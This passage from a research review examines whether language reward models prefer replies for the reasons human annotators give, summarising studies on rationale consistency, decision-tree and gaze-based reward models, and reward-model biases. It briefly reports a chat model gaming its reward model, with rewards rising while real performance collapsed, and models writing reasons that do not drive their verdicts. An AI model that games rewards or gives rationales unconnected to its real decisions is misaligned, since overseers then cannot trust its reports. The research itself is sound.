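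Response times would provide a separate check. Some pairs of clips would have equal partial returns but very different regret, and others would have equal regret but very different partial returns. People who judge by regret should answer the first kind quickly and the second kind slowly, while people who add up rewards should do the opposite. Reading time matters less here than with chatbot replies, because every clip can be the same length.

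Neither measure would be conclusive. People might look at the best route from the start out of curiosity, or judge it at a glance without opening every box. Tunnels would also help test whether people hold bad luck against the driver, which look-ups can't do. Researchers could show the same decision with a lucky exit and with an unlucky one, and see whether people's preferences change.

The answer would affect which model a developer should fit. If people rarely consider the best route from the start, the regret model relies on a comparison they don't make, and a model based on what they expect to happen next would be better. If they consider it but misjudge it, the developer would need to learn what they believe about the task before inferring what they want.

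## Whether language reward models prefer answers for the reasons people give

People who compare two chatbot replies can write down why they preferred one. A generative reward model is a language model that also generates written reasons before its verdict, instead of producing only a score. Developers usually train and test these models on the verdicts alone, but researchers can also compare the models' reasons with the ones people gave for the same pair of replies.

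Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons between answers that expert annotators explained in writing. They took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the comments on each comparison into separate points and dropped vague remarks, duplicates and contradictions. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points, averaging 4.4. They checked 93 of the lists of points by hand and found them faithful to the comments.

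The model under test lists its five most important reasons, then gives its verdict. Another language model compares this list with the human one and scores each match from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same reason with the same evidence. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. If comparison k has nₖ human points, and Sₖ is the highest total that one-to-one matching can reach, the model's rationale consistency over N comparisons is

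RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / nₖ

For example, a model that fully matches one of four human points and half matches another scores 1.5/4, or 0.375.

### Two right verdicts about an advertisement

In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The user set a "count limit" of 100. Reply A contained slogans with hashtags, and reply B contained labelled slogans under a heading that specified fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, as did OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o3.

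| Annotators' point | Did o3-mini give it? | Did o3 give it? |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |
| Share of points matched | 0% | 75% |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its labels and the promise in its heading, but didn't check the length of A's slogans. A reward model that trusts such a heading could give a high score to a reply that makes the promise and breaks it.

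The last of the four points counts against the reply that the annotators preferred. It is listed because the researchers told GPT-5 to keep only faults. The lists are therefore closer to inventories of both replies' faults than to records of why the annotators chose one reply over the other. Some faults are also debatable. For example, A's first slogan has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them.

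Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue other goals later. o3-mini's answer shows no sign of such a plan.

### Nineteen models and a ceiling near 0.4

The researchers tested 19 models. Those with more accurate verdicts generally matched more of the human points, but models with similar accuracy could differ widely in how many they matched. o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash's was well below Gemini 3 Pro's. Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

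Two very different language models gave nearly the same scores when used for the matching (R² = 0.983). The ranking of models was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with other annotators (rank correlation 0.85). These checks show that the measure is stable, but not that 0.4 is low, because two people who prefer the same reply may also notice different faults. HelpSteer3 includes comments from several annotators on each pair, so a researcher could score one annotator's list against another's to learn what a good result would be.

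Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a more lenient test in *R-Align*. They count how often a model's reasons miss the decisive difference between the replies, considering only the verdicts the model gets right. The table shows their results on HelpSteer3.

| Model | Verdicts right | Right verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
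| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

More capable models generally gave fewer wrong reasons, so the stronger models released since may do even better. Gemini 3 Pro's result is the least trustworthy in the table because the model also wrote the reference reasons from the annotators' comments and judged whether each model's reasons matched them. Its judgments agreed well with people's on 53 test cases, but all of them came from Qwen3-14B, so this check couldn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro favours its own reasons.

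Preferring answers for the wrong reasons could make a reward model worse for training, even if its verdicts are as accurate as another model's. Lai and colleagues trained a small chat model using RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as separate judges, whose verdicts were about equally accurate. The chat model improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge. With RRM-32B, the chat model's rewards kept rising while its performance on other tests collapsed.

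Across all seven reward models used this way, the chat model's later performance had a correlation of 0.947 with the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons, but only 0.366 with accuracy. But most of this gap comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 and 0.81, respectively. Checking the reasons gave a warning about RRM-32B that measuring accuracy did not, but one failure can't show how often that would happen.

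### Training on reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to give better reasons. A model received no reward for a wrong verdict. For a right one, the reward was higher if the model's list included more of the reasons people gave and placed them nearer the top. If people gave four reasons, matches in first and third place on the list give a reward of (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place give (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

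The table compares this method with training on verdicts alone. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and avoid favoring answers for their attractive style, and JudgeBench tests it on hard knowledge and reasoning questions. The last two rows give the scores of a chat model that the researchers trained with the larger reward model.

| Test | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
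|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14-billion-parameter model | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench, 30-billion-parameter model | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench, 14-billion-parameter model | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench, 30-billion-parameter model | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Chat model on hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Chat model on creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The gain on hard prompts is within the margin of error, but the one on creative writing is clearly outside it.

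Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdicts alone and fell to almost zero with both. The fall to almost zero is partly due to the training reward, which was based on a list of faults and so gave no credit for praise. The improvement in consistency carried over poorly to creative writing, where it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

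Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of right verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40% to 47%. When they also rewarded matching reasons, that share fell to 29%. A chat model trained with the result averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4. The two teams worked separately, but both used HelpSteer3 and Qwen3 models.

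This is good evidence that reasons are useful training data. It is weaker evidence that a reward model has to prefer answers for the same reasons people do, because a model learns more from a list of specific faults than from a single verdict, whoever wrote the list. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons that Lai and colleagues used in training, after being told which reply had won. Those reasons seem to have helped even though no annotator had given them.

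### Reasons that people make up afterwards

Comparing a model's reasons with the reasons people give reveals little about how people decide if people don't know their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In the experiments, people were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, and sometimes aware of it but not of its effect. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses using general ideas about what would plausibly cause them. A language model could learn the same ideas from text and give the same reasons as people without judging replies the way they do.

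*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this problem on chatbot replies. Fifty people chose between pairs of replies, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen reply for the rejected one. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they weren't just making up a defence of the reply in front of them, though anyone explaining a choice they never made is making up at least part of the explanation.

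The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the reports people give while they are still thinking. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) supports them. Speaking during a decision produced more material than reporting afterwards, and revealed more about the steps leading to the decision. But in one set of experiments, speaking while choosing between gambles changed people's accuracy. Annotators' written comments are probably closer to reports given afterwards. Morris and colleagues found that such reports were often accurate, but their participants chose between options with a few clear attributes, and chatbot replies don't have those.

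A reason can be good even if it didn't cause the choice. Reply A leaves out the name "Tips" whether or not the omission influenced any annotator, and a reward model that checks for the name is more useful than one that gives higher scores to replies with emoji. High rationale consistency is therefore better evidence that a model can give human-like reasons for its verdicts than that it reaches them the way people do.

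### Reasons that don't drive the score

A model's written reasons may not produce its verdict either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning often defends a biased decision instead of causing it. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Their final method rewards the model for both, but it could still write suitable reasons that didn't produce its verdict.

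Changing the replies would be a more direct test. If o3 prefers B because A leaves out the name "Tips", adding it to A's slogans should make o3 less likely to choose B. If adding the name has no effect but adding emoji to A changes the verdict, the written reasons are misleading. The test also works on ordinary reward models, which give a score without reasons.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and these models have roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Two models from the same developer ranked different tokens first, one "love" and the other "freedom". Their lowest-ranked tokens differed more. One model's were mostly slurs and words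 for violence, while the other's were mostly fragments of computer code.

The researchers then compared the models with people, using data from a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Two models would therefore put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model and the visitors would do so about 65% of the time.

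One disturbing difference is that "Black people" ranked around 200th of about 7,500 items for the visitors, but around 6,600th on average for the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected replies of training data meant to make models harmless. A model could learn to penalize the name instead of the abuse around it. It would still score abusive replies correctly, so a test made up of such replies wouldn't reveal the mistake.

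The models also tended to give common words higher scores, although being common doesn't make a word a better answer. Reward models built on the same base model ranked words more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for the reward models' positions on a public leaderboard. Some of a reward model's preferences may therefore come from the text its base model was trained on rather than from people's choices between replies.

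The comparison with people is rough, because the visitors weren't a representative sample, saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. Single tokens are also unlike the replies in the models' training data. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, because nine of the ten were among the leaderboard's top 20 and all ten were given the same question.

### Decision trees

Another option is to build a reward model whose steps anyone can read. In a 2025 post for the RLHFlow project, Min Li did this with decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, here about each reply's ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One question might be whether the first reply's helpfulness rating is at least one point above the second's. After at most three questions, the tree gives the share of similar training pairs in which the first reply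 was preferred.

Li first used the trees to compare judges, fitting one to human choices and others to the choices of individual language models. The human tree started with helpfulness, followed by correctness and then coherence. GPT-4o's tree had the same order, but the tree for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, started with verbosity. Each tree describes only the judge it was fitted to, so GPT-4o's tree is not evidence about people.

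To build the reward model, Li trained an existing model to predict the five ratings, then fitted a tree to human annotators' choices from HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset. The resulting model scored 95.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 94.3% for the model it was built on. Using a readable tree for the last step therefore did not reduce accuracy on that test.

A neural network still produces the ratings, so the hardest step remains hidden. "Helpfulness" here means how helpful a reply is overall, so a tree that starts with it explains little more than that people prefer the reply they consider better. The order of the questions isn't necessarily the order in which people think, because the fitting method would put the most predictive question first even if annotators weighed all five qualities at once. One advantage of trees over the two-stage model by Cousins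 and colleagues is that they can ignore small differences between options, as some people described doing when they chose between kidney patients.

### Where people look in a reply

Eye movements could provide evidence that doesn't depend on people's explanations. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read and judged pairs of chatbot replies, 720 replies in all. People spent slightly longer per word on the replies they rejected. The effect size was 0.20. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the rejected reply got more time per word in roughly 58% of pairs.

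Even this small effect is hard to interpret. The researchers identified the rejected reply from the original dataset's labels, not from the choices of the people whose eyes they tracked. Preferred replies were also longer, and people may skim long texts. Each reply appeared on its own screen, so the recordings can't show anyone looking back and forth between two replies.

Studies that report better reward models use artificial data instead. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), a program predicted how long people would look at each word, and the reward model received these predictions along with the text. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one dataset, a gain of about 18 of 416 test pairs, and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another, where the original model was barely better than guessing.

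Readers also take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, mostly to the right in English. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. Average accuracy over six training runs rose from 68.4% to 74.7%, but only from 70.3% to 71.9% with another way of combining gaze and text. In most of their tests, the reward model learned to spread reading time further to the right than to the left, as human readers do.

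Response times come from the person choosing, but reading times that software predicts from the text contain no information about that person, and the reward model already has the text. The predictions may help by directing the model to informative words, or the extra components may help regardless of the numbers they receive. Training on shuffled predictions would help distinguish these explanations, as shuffling would for response times.
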